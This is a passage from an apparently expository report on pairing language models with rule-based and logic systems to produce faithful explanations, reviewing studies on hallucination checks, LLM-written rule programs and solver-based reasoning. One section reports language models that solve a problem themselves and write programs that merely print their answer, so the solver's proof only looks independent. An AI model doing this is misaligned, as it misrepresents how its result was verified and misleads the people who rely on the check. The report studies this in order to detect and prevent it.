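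The scores also don't reflect how reliable a rule is. Gemini worded one rule as "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." The annotators could rate this as fully correct because it contains every part of the rule. But the sentence reads like a general truth, and AMIE keeps rules that hold only one time in ten in the graph. A careful version would include the rule's confidence, which AMIE already calculates.

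Templates seem more practical here than Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) suggest in a shorter paper also called *Rule2Text*. They argue that templates are impractical because someone would have to write one for every rule, but a developer could write one phrase for each relation and join the phrases with "if", "and" and "then". The biomedical graph in the longer paper produced 145,114 rules but has only 51 relations. The sentences would be stiff, but they would not change "athletes" to "tennis players".

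### Losing an exception

The rules that AMIE finds have no exceptions, whereas rules for decisions often do. The bank's program from the earlier sections has this one:

```
approved :- application, not flagged.
```

A language model rewording this rule in friendly language might write, "Once we have your application, we approve it." The sentence is fluent, and true for most customers if the bank flags few of them. But it omits the exception, and a customer who is refused could quote it against the bank.

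To catch this, a second language model can list the conditions in the sentence without seeing the rule. An ordinary program then compares the list with the rule:

| Condition | In the rule | In the sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `application` | must be present | must be present | match |
| `flagged` | must be absent | not mentioned | exception missing |

The program reports the missing condition, and the first model tries again: "We approve an application unless something flags it." Both conditions now match.

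The check can still miss errors. "We approve an application once we have confirmed that nothing flags it" would also pass, although `not flagged` means only that the program cannot derive a flag. The check can also fail because its source is incomplete. If the bank checks its letters against a justification tree from xclingo, which leaves out negative conditions, the tree contains only the application, so the faulty sentence passes. A tree from s(CASP) would include the negative condition and expose the error.

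Some systems make the comparison easier by having the model cite its sources. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), the model must list the numbers of the statements its explanation uses, and a separate reasoning program verifies each step. A program can check such numbers exactly, without a second language model. But a sentence can cite the right rule and still misstate it, so the letter that omitted the exception could still have cited the correct rule number.

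*ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a more cautious design. Templates write the sentences for the rules and the explanation trace, and the language model only answers questions about them. Before the user sees an answer, the server checks every citation and quotation against the source documents. If a draft fails, the model gets one more attempt, and if that also fails, the user sees a short notice. The model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a passage it has quoted correctly, but this does not affect the explanation written by the templates.

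### Checking a list of factors

For a statistical classifier, the extracted material is usually a table of SHAP values, which are Shapley scores for how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, automated the check for such tables. A language model reads the generated text and records each factor's rank, direction and value, and a simple rule compares these with the table. In one text about a student's exam, the check found the wrong number for how often the student went out, a reversed effect for weekend drinking and two factors in the wrong order.

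Of the 100 starting texts, 30 contained at least one error. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised them using the reported errors, 6 were still faulty, and after a second revision 3 were. Telling the model exactly how to correct each error did not help and left 8 or 9 faulty texts. The starting texts were the worst of four sets from an older DeepSeek model, so 30 per cent overstates how often a current model would make such errors.

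He and Martens also tried adding another agent to suggest smoother transitions. The accuracy of the ranking fell on four of the five datasets, so a final edit for style can undo a correction.

The figure of 3 covers only errors that the check can find. A text that mentions "many" absences without giving a number counts as correct. He and Martens looked for false alarms, which they reduced by letting five models vote, but not for errors that the check had missed. Checks of this kind also cannot test what the model adds. *How good is my story?* (2024), which introduced the extraction method, notes that assumptions in a text have no counterpart in the SHAP table. For example, a text may say that repeated failures indicate low engagement with school, but the table contains only a score for the failures.

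### Better stories

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, want explanations to contain exactly such connections. They distinguish descriptions, which list factors, from narratives, which link them into an account of why the prediction came about. They propose seven metrics, all of which use perplexity (PPL), a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Two of them are

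$$\text{continuity} = \frac{PPL_{shuffled} - PPL_{ordered}}{PPL_{ordered}}, \qquad \text{fluency} = \frac{D^2}{\ln PPL}$$

where $D$ is the share of word pairs in the text that are distinct. Shuffling the sentences of a narrative should make it much less predictable, while a list should suffer less. In their example, perplexity rises from 15.10 to 22.89 for a narrative, which gives 0.52, and from 4.65 to 6.49 for a templated list, which gives 0.40.

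For the other five metrics, the researchers add the sentences one at a time and fit the curve $A r^x + C$ to the perplexity after $x$ sentences. A small $r$ means that the text quickly becomes predictable. Each metric divides $r$ by the square of the share of distinct word pairs, connectives, cause-and-effect phrases, distinct words or verbs. Lower scores are better.

The study covers six datasets, including ones on loans, strokes and repeat offending, with 30 predictions from each. TalkToModel fills in a template, while Explingo and XAIstories use a language model (GPT-4.1 in this study) to write the text. On average across the seven metrics, XAIstories did best, and TalkToModel and the original Explingo did worst.

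This ranking is less informative than it looks because TalkToModel and the original Explingo each write a single sentence. Six of the seven metrics are undefined for a single sentence, and the study gives the lowest rank in those cases. Cedro and Martens also tested a version of TalkToModel with its template split into several sentences. It had the best score of all on the connectives metric in four of the six datasets, and it differed significantly from XAIstories only on the fluency metric. With six datasets, though, the test could detect only large differences.

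None of Explingo's metrics compares the text with the SHAP values, and nobody read the texts to judge them. In one published example, a 22-year-old who asked to borrow 3,632 euros was classified as a good credit risk. The amount scored +0.13, the age −0.12, and renting a home −0.04. In the researchers' sample narrative, positive values push towards bad risk, so youth and renting both helped the applicant. One version of Explingo wrote that the applicant's young age had raised the risk. Another, which had instructions to write a narrative, correctly said that age had lowered the risk but wrongly said that renting had raised it. It ended by saying that the amount tipped the prediction towards higher risk.

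The check used by He and Martens would find these reversed signs, but it might miss the problem in the template. The template gives a prediction of good credit risk, followed by the statement that the loan amount had "a positive influence on the prediction". The sign matches the table, but a reader would conclude that asking for a larger loan had helped.

### What readers make of the text

People mostly prefer a language model's text. *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) compares a language model's explanations of a decision tree's output with rule-based ones. Readers scored 39.5 per cent higher on a quiz with the model's explanations, and rated their quality as high nearly twice as often. They also gave the model's explanations higher marks for background knowledge, which cannot be checked against the tree's output. Zhang and colleagues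 likewise found that people preferred a language model's explanations to those of baseline methods, but had difficulty recognising invented facts in them.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a larger study from November 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people charts that explained seven predictions, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used such charts gained most.

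The study measured whether people felt they understood the model better, not whether they did. It also had no templated text for comparison, so any written explanation might have had the same effect. Trust may also have risen because the prompt told the language model to include accuracy improvements from the original studies where available. The text for a chart of a circuit board, for example, said that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, which would reassure even a reader who had learned nothing about the prediction. The text was nearly 200 words long, yet people spent only about 5 per cent longer on the page, and the difference was not significant.

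Higher trust is welcome only if the decision is right. Three experiments bear on wrong decisions, although none of them compares a template with a language model's text:

- In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation made them less likely to accept a wrong answer.
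- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice about equally often with and without them (37.7 and 40.0 per cent).
- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. With the model's explanations, they recovered from 47.5 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5 per cent when they saw only the answer.

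The LSAT result is the most encouraging, but the task is unusual because everything needed to answer a question is on the page, so a reader can follow the explanation and find any flaw in it. An applicant who reads a letter from a bank cannot see the classifier or the SHAP table. The finding on inconsistencies also suggests a risk in polishing, since a language model that removes a contradiction in the source also removes a sign that might have made the reader doubt the decision.

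### Letting the model choose but not write

A language model can also improve the wording without writing any of it. Kevin Knight and colleagues proposed in 1995 that a rule-based generator produce many versions of a sentence and a statistical model pick the best. In *Enhancing Data-to-Text Systems with Neural-Symbolic Methods*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Ke (2024) tried this on questions about a bank transfer. A simple grammar wrote 10,000 sentences for each question, and a small language model, FLAN-T5 with 783 million weights, scored each sentence by its probability, adjusted for length. Generating and scoring the sentences took about three minutes. The model ranked "A payment was given by Alice named Alice named Alice" near the bottom, so the grammar's author did not have to write rules against such repetitions.

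The main difficulty was that language models assign higher probability to bland sentences. When asked how much Alice had paid Bill, a model might rate "Alice paid Bill" as more probable than "Alice paid Bill 2000 euro". The models that Ke tested chose the informative answer for at most half of 20 such pairs, and one did so for only two. When the prompt also contained the details of the transfer, FLAN-T5 chose correctly every time, even after Ke shuffled the words of those details into nonsense. Ke suggests that the details help by making rare words such as "2000" more probable, not by providing information about what happened.

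In this design, the model cannot invent a fact, because every sentence comes from the grammar. It can still choose a sentence that leaves out what the reader asked for, and it is unlikely to catch the grammar's mistakes. If Concept2Text used such a model instead of picking its wordings at random, the model could filter out awkward sentences. But the sentence that placed the growth in student numbers in the wrong years is fluent, and a model that scores shuffled data as highly as ordered data has no evident way to detect the error.

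## What happens when a language model writes the rules?

A developer can use a language model only while building a symbolic system, to write its rules, instead of having it reword every text the system produces. The finished system then runs without a neural network, and anyone can read, test and edit its rules. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes this approach for business software and calls the building phase compilation. According to *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026), the generated code becomes the explanation, and any error in it is a programming error that someone can find and fix.

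This is true of each step the finished program takes. But a model can write far more rules than a person can read, and a readable rule can still be wrong.

### One template for each relation

The simplest design needs one sentence template for each relation in the data. In *ASPIRO*, Vejvar and Fujimoto (2023) had language models write these templates. For the fact "Mario, creator, Shigeru Miyamoto", a template might be `<subject> was created by <object>`, which works for any character and any creator. A short program checks that each template contains `<subject>` and `<object>` exactly once each and no other placeholder. If a template fails, a model receives the list of errors and tries again. In the largest test, GPT-3 wrote 719 faulty templates out of 4,299, and up to five retries by GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the number to 239.

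This check covers only the form of a template. `<subject> created <object>` would pass, even though it produces the sentence "Mario created Miyamoto". Another check compares the template's wording with the name of the relation, but it first replaces both placeholders with the same word, so it cannot detect a reversed relation either. Vejvar and Fujimoto acknowledge that only the model's general knowledge protects against this error.

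### A rule for each combination

A program that uses one template per fact writes one short sentence after another. Warczyński, Lango and Dusek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, therefore had a model write Python rules for whole combinations of relations. In simplified form, such a rule might look like this:

```
if relations == {"birthplace", "birth year"}:
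    text = f"{person} was born in {birthplace} in {birth_year}."
```

From two facts about Chopin, the rule produces "Chopin was born in Poland in 1810." A fixed program splits a longer list of facts into combinations that have a rule, applies the rules and joins the results.

The researchers used the WebNLG data, in which people wrote a text for each set of facts. The training examples produced 3,408 rules. The model then invented more examples to cover more combinations of relations, which brought the total to over 113,000 rules. The added rules made up about 97 per cent of the total but barely changed the automatic scores. The 372 relations in the 2020 English training data form 69,006 possible pairs, before counting larger combinations, although many of those pairs never occur together.

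Some of the rules contain words that do not depend on the data, such as "He", "his" and "prestigious". A rule that always outputs "He" is wrong for every woman in the data, and a rule that always outputs "prestigious" adds praise that the data do not support. A program without a neural network can therefore hallucinate too. The language model puts the unsupported word in the rule, and the word then appears every time the rule fires.

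In ratings of 75 texts, 13 per cent of the rule-based system's texts had major hallucinations, compared with 7 per cent of those by a prompted language model. That is about ten texts against five. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the rules were safer. Warczyński and colleagues report that the rules scored better than direct prompting of the same model on the automatic measures BLEU and BLEURT. The system's texts also had fewer hallucinations than those by BART, an older language model that they had fine-tuned on the same data.

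### Five agents and sixteen programs

Two of the three researchers, Mateusz Lango and Ondřej Dušek, tried a design with much less code in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025). They divided the work among five agents, most of which were language models, each with instructions for a single job.

1. The test engineer receives a list of all relations in the data, with one example fact for each. It writes sample inputs, 50 at a time, until at least three tests cover every relation.
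2. The software architect lists the functions that the program needs and describes what each should do.
3. The software engineer writes the functions one by one.
4. The evaluator runs the program on the tests, and a language model answers yes or no to whether each text describes its facts correctly. It stops after five failures.
5. The code analyst studies the failures and decides whether the engineer should rewrite certain functions or the architect should start again.

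The cycle ends when the program passes every test or after 25 rounds (10 for GPT-4.1). Lango and Dušek ran it three times and kept the program that passed the most tests. The agents need only the facts, not texts written by people.

For WebNLG, this produced 16 programs, one for each topic, averaging 168 lines each, or about 2,700 lines in total. A typical program groups the facts by subject, turns some of them into modifiers and builds a clause from the rest. The example in the agents' instructions starts from two facts about a School of Business, that its country is Denmark and that it has 737 academic staff. The country becomes a modifier, and the result is "Denmark's School of Business has an academic staff size of 737 people."

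### Comparing the programs with a prompted model

Lango and Dušek compared the programs with a fine-tuned BART and with Llama 3.3, a 2024 model that they prompted to write the texts directly. BLEURT, unlike BLEU, is computed by a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and it can be negative. A language model assigned the scores in the last three columns.

| System | BLEU | BLEURT | Grammatical | Additions | Omissions |
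|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.44 | 0.13 | 69% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 0.36 | 0.11 | 75% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Program by GPT-4.1 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 73% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| Program by Qwen 3 235B | 0.39 | 0.18 | 73% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Program by Llama 3.3 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 64% | 4.9% | 12.6% |

The two best programs, written by GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, did better on most measures than the prompted model, but that model was the weaker Llama 3.3. Only Llama wrote both a program and texts, and its program did worse than its texts in every column. On a second dataset, OpenDialKG, Llama's program had a higher BLEU score than its texts (0.31 against 0.20), but also more additions and omissions. Finding out whether GPT-4.1 is better used as a programmer or as a writer would require prompting it for texts as well. Models have since improved greatly at both tasks, so the comparison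 needs repeating with current ones.

The programs are much faster than the neural models. Those written by GPT-4.1 generated the texts for the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor. Llama 3.3 took 6,360 seconds, about an hour and three quarters, on a graphics card, and BART took 249 seconds.

Llama 3.3 had four roles in this study. It was the baseline, wrote one set of programs, decided during building whether each program passed its tests, and judged the final texts. The agents had therefore adjusted the programs to suit the model that later judged them, which favours the programs. But a judge may also be lenient towards texts in its own style, which favours the baseline. The scores don't show which effect was larger.

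The programs had their biggest lead on the facts with swapped names from the 2024 shared task, where the judge found additions in 21 per cent of the prompted model's texts but only 7 per cent of those from the programs GPT-4.1 wrote. On invented facts, the prompted model did better (1.8 against 3.6 per cent). The programs' rate of additions was also twice as high on swapped facts as on true ones, although nothing in their code depends on whether a fact is true. Some of that difference may come from the judge, and some from names that no longer fit the sentence around them.

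Six specialists in language generation, all from the researchers' institution, also read the texts that each of three systems produced for 100 randomly chosen inputs. The earlier comparison of error rates drew on this study, and the table gives the complete results.

| System | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Not fluent | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 22% | 40% | 25% | 20% | 8% |
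| Llama 3.3, prompted | 7% | 5% | 6% | 22% | 2% |
| Programs by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% | 2% |

This is the best evidence for the design, because people judged the texts and agreed well with each other, but they judged only 100 texts. If the language model's figure of 2.9 per cent for additions were right, a sample of that size would contain none about one time in twenty, so either the figure is too high or the sample contained none by chance. The fluency figures are also coarse, because raters only marked whether a text had grammatical errors or was hard to read, so a stiff but correct sentence counted as fluent. In the shared tasks described earlier, where raters used finer scales, rule-based systems scored clearly lower on fluency.

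The programs also failed on data unlike the data they were built for. Some crashed on facts from another collection because its dates were in a different format. For example, a program that splits "1961-03-28" at the hyphens may stop with an error at "28 March 1961", which a language model would read easily. The agents had written their tests from the original data, so no test contained the new format. A crash is at least easy to notice, and a programmer can add the missing format in one place.

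### Finding the responsible line

Lango and Dušek also tested whether people could follow the generated code. Two Python developers, one with two years of experience and one with more than ten, first studied the programs GPT-4.1 had written. They then received 25 texts, each with one randomly chosen word highlighted, and had to name the line of code that had produced the word. An answer counted as right if deleting that line removed the word from the text. Every answer was right, and the developers took 9.6 seconds on average. By comparison, an experienced researcher needs an hour or two to understand an attribution graph for one prompt.

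The criterion is lenient because it cannot distinguish the exact source of a word from any other line the text depends on. For example, deleting the line that joins the finished sentences would also make the word disappear. Still, the criterion tests a causal claim by changing the program, and most explanations of language models don't allow such a test.

For the second task, the developers repaired the code that had generated each text in which the raters had found an omission. They worked without AI assistants, and nearly every repair took less than five minutes. A person then confirmed that nothing was missing any more. This check did not show whether a repair had damaged other texts, but the programs are so fast that comparing the old and new versions on the entire test set would take under 15 seconds.

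Both developers found the code fully understandable, although it contained some unused parts. But they were professional programmers who had studied it beforehand, so the experiment provides little evidence of how transparent the code would be to a doctor or a loan applicant, who would need someone else to read it for them.

### How many rules can a person read?

A single error can be quick to fix even when a system has many rules. Warczyński and colleagues report repairs of about three minutes in the system with 113,000 rules. To fix a wrong sentence, someone needs to find only the rule that produced it, but they would have to consider all the rules to know what the system might write in future.

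*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) also distinguishes the total size of a model from the amount of computation behind one result. It suggests that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network, by the strict standard that a person should be able to take in the entire model at once. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) says lists become daunting at only about ten rules.

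Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how the size of a rule set affects the people reading it. They invented rules about which foods or medicines suit certain aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and analysed answers from 52 to 70 people in each of six experiments. The rule sets had 2 to 10 lines. Each additional line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each newly defined concept added about six. Accuracy did not fall significantly. People were slowest to answer whether a change to the input would change the result, a question an engineer has to ask before editing a rule.

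At one second per line, a person would need 31 hours to read the larger system's 113,000 rules once and 45 minutes to read the 2,700 lines of the 16 programs. These are very rough minimums, because nobody in the experiment had to remember more than ten lines. Even so, a careful reader could understand the 16 programs in a few days, whereas the larger system is readable only one rule at a time.

A developer who has noticed one unjustified "prestigious" can quickly search for every rule that contains the word. But a search finds only what someone thought to look for, and a rule that swaps a parent and a child contains no suspicious word.

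People in the experiment answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a condition was written inside the rule than when it was defined separately as a new concept. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. This also complicates the common programming advice to divide a long rule into short, named ones. The 16 short programs and the Prolog rules of Concept2Text both consist of many such named functions.

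### Rules that a person approves

Simonazzi and Dal Palù use language models more cautiously, to extend the handwritten Prolog rules of Concept2Text. One agent, the Writer, produces example sentences for a feature of the language. The Planner works out the pattern and describes the rules needed, and the Developer turns the description into Prolog. A person chooses the feature, can correct the result of each stage, and decides which rules enter the system.

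To teach the system about expressions of time, the Writer produced "I have been studying English for five years" and "They have been living in this city since 2010". From these, the Planner concluded that a duration takes "for" and a calendar date takes "since". The Developer wrote two rules, shown here in simplified form and with the Italian names translated:

```
relation(en, pp, duration, Tree, "for") :-
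    has_class(Tree, C),
    ( isa(C, duration_unit)
    ; member(C, [week, month, year, time, period]) ).

relation(en, pp, starting_point, Tree, "since") :-
    has_attribute(Tree, date(_, _, _)).
```

The semicolon means "or", and each underscore stands for any value. The program writes "for" if the expression contains a unit of duration, either from its common knowledge or from the five words in the list. It writes "since" if the expression contains a date with three parts, presumably a day, a month and a year.

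The rules are short enough that a reader can look for gaps. "Day" is not in the list, so "for three days" works only if the program's common knowledge includes days as a unit of duration. The Writer's example, "since 2010", gives only a year, so the "since" rule covers it only if the program stores a year as a date with the month and day left blank. The rule does not cover "since the merger" at all. The rules also choose only the preposition, so another part of the program has to make sure that "since" goes with "have been living" and not with "live".

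A more serious problem appears in the rule that turns "A is greater than B" into "B is less than A". It swaps the two things and looks up the opposite comparison, which in translation reads:

```
( Type = greater -> Inverse = less
; Type = less    -> Inverse = greater
; Inverse = Type )
```

The last line leaves every comparison word except "greater" and "less" unchanged. This is correct for "equal", but "A is steeper than B" would become "B is steeper than A", the opposite of what the data show. A condition elsewhere in the program may restrict the rule to safe cases. If not, the program will write a grammatical but false sentence with a complete rule trace, and anyone approving the rule would have to notice the fault in one short line.

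The agents can start from one concept tree, which gives precise rules that apply to few cases. They can also start from the list of existing rules, which gives more general rules that need stricter checking, such as one for switching between active and passive sentences. Simonazzi and Dal Palù report that some proposals were inconsistent or too general and that the person filtered them out, but they do not say how many.

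The language model calls cost about two euro cents for each task listed in the 2026 study, so the main expense is the time of a person who understands both Prolog and grammar. The researchers say that the agents reduced the work and increased the number of different sentences, but they measured neither, and they did not ask readers to rate the results. The study shows that the method can produce working rules, but not how good those rules are.

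### Readable rules with an unreadable origin

A person who finds an odd threshold in a handwritten rule can ask the rule's author about it. If a language model wrote the rule, asking the model is of little use, because its answer may be as unfaithful as its other explanations of its own behaviour.

In *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs* (2025), Dávila Quintero compares a language model to a compiled program whose source code nobody can see, and proposes prompting the model to write out its knowledge as rules. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received four emails, each with its author, thread, length and location, and whether the user had read it. It proposed two rules: skip long emails and read short ones, regardless of the other properties. The rules fit all four emails. But each property has two possible values, so there are 16 kinds of email, and the rules also cover the 12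 kinds that weren't in the examples, such as a short reply in an existing thread. A reader can't tell from the rules which decisions are based on the examples and which are guesses by the model.

A controlled experiment shows how much such hidden knowledge contributes. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) had a language model write rules for classification tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will offend again. The model receives a sample of up to 100 cases and proposes one rule. An ordinary program tests the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to the cases that the rules so far get wrong, and prompts the model for another. The resulting sets had a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the settings, which is close to a size people can read.

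The researchers then replaced every meaningful name in the data, such as column and category names, with an arbitrary code. The average error rose from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent. The numbers in the data had not changed, so the model must have used what it already knew about the things named. This knowledge improved the rules, but someone reading a rule cannot tell whether a condition came from the cases or from the model's training text, which might include prejudice about a group of people.

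The origin of a rule matters less if someone can test the rule well. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system that writes search patterns to find personal information in court decisions. When the system revised its patterns without testing them on separate examples, the score for dates, quantities and case numbers fell from 74 to 63 out of 100, because the model fitted the patterns to the particular failures it had seen. When the system accepted only changes that held up on separate examples, the score rose to 84. Testing did not catch every error, though. One pattern for quantities found two correct matches and no wrong ones in the separate examples, but on new documents it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, which look like fractions.

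This kind of testing is harder for generated text, which has no single correct wording to count errors against. Lango and Dušek's agents use language models to write the program, write its tests and judge the results. If the models make the same mistake, such as swapping parent and child in a relation with an ambiguous name, the program can pass every test and still be wrong.

Checks for harmful code have similar gaps. The automatic safety check in *Compiled AI* was right 87.5 per cent of the time and raised no false alarms, so its mistakes were all cases of letting unsafe code through.

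An auditor also cannot find out where a rule came from by repeating the building process. Kovács and colleagues built their rules twice with the same settings and got scores of 78.7 and 80.9, because the language model gave different answers. The finished rules behave the same way every time, but rebuilding them may not produce the same ones, so a developer has to keep the exact version in use. Keeping the material from each stage would also help. In Simonazzi and Dal Palù's system, a later reader could learn from the example sentences and the Planner's instructions that the "since" rule was meant for calendar dates, and that one of the sentences it came from was about a bare year.

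## What happens when a language model translates a problem into logic for a solver?

A language model can also translate while a system is in use, turning a question, and sometimes the document that contains the relevant rules, into a logic program. A solver derives the answer from that program, and the solver's proof serves as the explanation.

In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model rewrote a logic problem as facts, rules and a query, a solver worked out the result, and a template or a language model put the result into words. With the language models of that time, this method beat chain-of-thought prompting by an average of 18.4 per cent across five datasets. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues proposed the same year, translates a question into Python, Datalog (a simpler relative of Prolog) or the planning language PDDL, according to *Multi-Step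 Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024).

### Rules for stories and diseases

Later systems also obtain the rules automatically. Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, start from short stories. In one, John is carrying a football, goes to the kitchen, picks up an apple, goes to the park, picks up a baseball and drops the football. The language model Llama 3.3 turns each sentence into a fact with a time. A learning program, ILASP, then looks for the shortest set of ASP rules that gives the right answers to sample questions. In simplified notation, the rules for carrying things are:

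```
starts(carry(P,O), T) :- happens(got(P,O), T).
stops(carry(P,O), T)  :- happens(drop(P,O), T).
```

Here `P` is a person, `O` an object and `T` a time. The system also has general rules under which anything that has started continues until something stops it. From these, the solver derives that John ends up with the apple and the baseball.

Borroto and colleagues tested the system on bAbI, a collection of 20 types of simple question about short stories. It learned rules for 15 types without help and made no mistakes on them. It managed two more after the researchers simplified the learning task or added a rule for counting, but it could not manage the other three. A computer generated the stories from a few people, places and objects, so their sentences are much easier to translate than those in a contract or a medical textbook.

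The diagnosis program of Gemou and Lamprou, a student project from 2023, started from medical texts. It correctly diagnosed 95 per cent of the chickenpox cases in a public dataset and all the cases of pneumonia and the common cold. This accuracy is no evidence that the individual rules are sound. Gemou and Lamprou had explicitly prompted the language model for rules that link one symptom to another, such as those leading from loss of appetite to high fever. The program must also return at least one diagnosis, and it may assume missing symptoms at a small penalty for each. A patient with a sprained ankle would therefore presumably be diagnosed with some disease in the rules, through a valid derivation from symptoms the program had assumed.

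### What the solver guarantees

The solver guarantees that the answer follows from the written program. This is valuable when the rules interact. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. In their example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10 per cent tax:

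$$(37.50 \times 0.6 + 10) \times 1.1 = 35.75$$

The chatbot answers that the money is not enough. But visitors may pay part of the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using credits lowers the discount to 25 per cent, so the fee rises to $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash:

$$(9 + 23.125) \times 1.1 = 35.34$$

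The solver found this combination and returned it as a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the chatbot's answer.

### A valid proof of the wrong answer

The solver does not check that the program means the same as the text. Pan and colleagues say the reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct.

An and colleagues also tested Ryanair's refund policy. It begins with the general rule that passengers who did not travel get no refund if their flight operated. Exceptions come later in the document, for instance for passengers whom the airline denied boarding. Suppose the language model translates only the general rule, and a passenger who was turned away at the gate asks for a refund:

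```
no_refund :- operated, not travelled.

operated.   denied_boarding.
```

The solver derives `no_refund`. The proof is that the flight operated and there is no evidence that the passenger travelled. Both reasons are true, the rule is in the policy, and the conclusion is wrong. The fact `denied_boarding` does not appear in the proof because no rule uses it. A correct translation would be:

```
no_refund :- operated, not travelled, not exception.
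exception :- denied_boarding.
```

In the actual test, the language model translated both rules but did not connect them. One rule denied this passenger a refund and the other granted it, so the solver reported a contradiction and listed the two rules, which a person could then correct. If the translation omits the exception, the solver has no contradiction to report. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes Catala, a programming language for tax law in which exceptions override general rules. Such a language makes exceptions easier to write down, but it cannot supply one that the translator overlooked.

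The more rules an answer depends on, the more likely a language model is to mistranslate at least one. If the model translates each rule correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all the rules right 59 per cent of the time when there are five (0.9^5) and 12 per cent of the time when there are twenty. To get all five right 90 per cent of the time, it would have to translate each rule correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

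Translation errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that mishandles one exception will probably mishandle similar ones. When each of five rules has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 50 per cent if errors never occur together and 90 per cent if they always do. A program with a wrong rule can still give the right answer to anyone the rule doesn't affect.

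### When the model solves the problem first

The guarantee also means little if the program already contains the answer. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in three chairs, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A proper translation states these constraints, but a language model may instead work out a seating plan in its chain of thought and write a program that contains only "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3". The proof that Ann sits in chair 1 then just repeats a fact listed in the program.

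Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to translate scheduling problems, logic puzzles and planning tasks. In 85 per cent of them, the model did some of the solver's work in its chain of thought. Most programs still computed the answer independently, but of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9 per cent) reused at least part of the model's own answer, and 47 of these simply printed it. When the model's answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, but 32 per cent of the 84 that computed the answer independently were right.

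A person who reads the program can easily spot a printed answer, which a test of the output alone would miss. To prevent this, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in each problem with placeholders and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This removed 97 per cent of the solving without lowering accuracy. The method should suit data-to-text generation, where the data are usually separate from the rules.

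### Tax law with and without a solver

The best comparisons of models with and without a solver use SARA, a set of invented cases about nine sections of the US tax code. Its makers edited the sections to remove ambiguity and translated them into Prolog by hand. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) had models calculate the exact tax in 100 cases. They counted a program that crashed, gave no usable result or ran for more than ten seconds as no answer.

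| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no solver | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, translates law and case | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, no solver | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, translates law and case | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, translates the case only | 86 | 9 | 5 |

The solver helped o3 considerably. GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers with it, but mainly because it gave fewer answers, and 20 per cent of the answers it did give were still wrong. GPT-5 did best with the handwritten Prolog rules and five similar cases that people had already translated.

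In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) compared twelve models, always using the handwritten rules for the solver. They also changed the numbers in the rules and cases, or paraphrased cases that involved no calculation. The table shows their results averaged over the models.

| Questions | No solver, original | No solver, changed | Solver, original | Solver, changed |
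|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much tax is due | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| Yes or no, with numbers | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| Yes or no, without calculation | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

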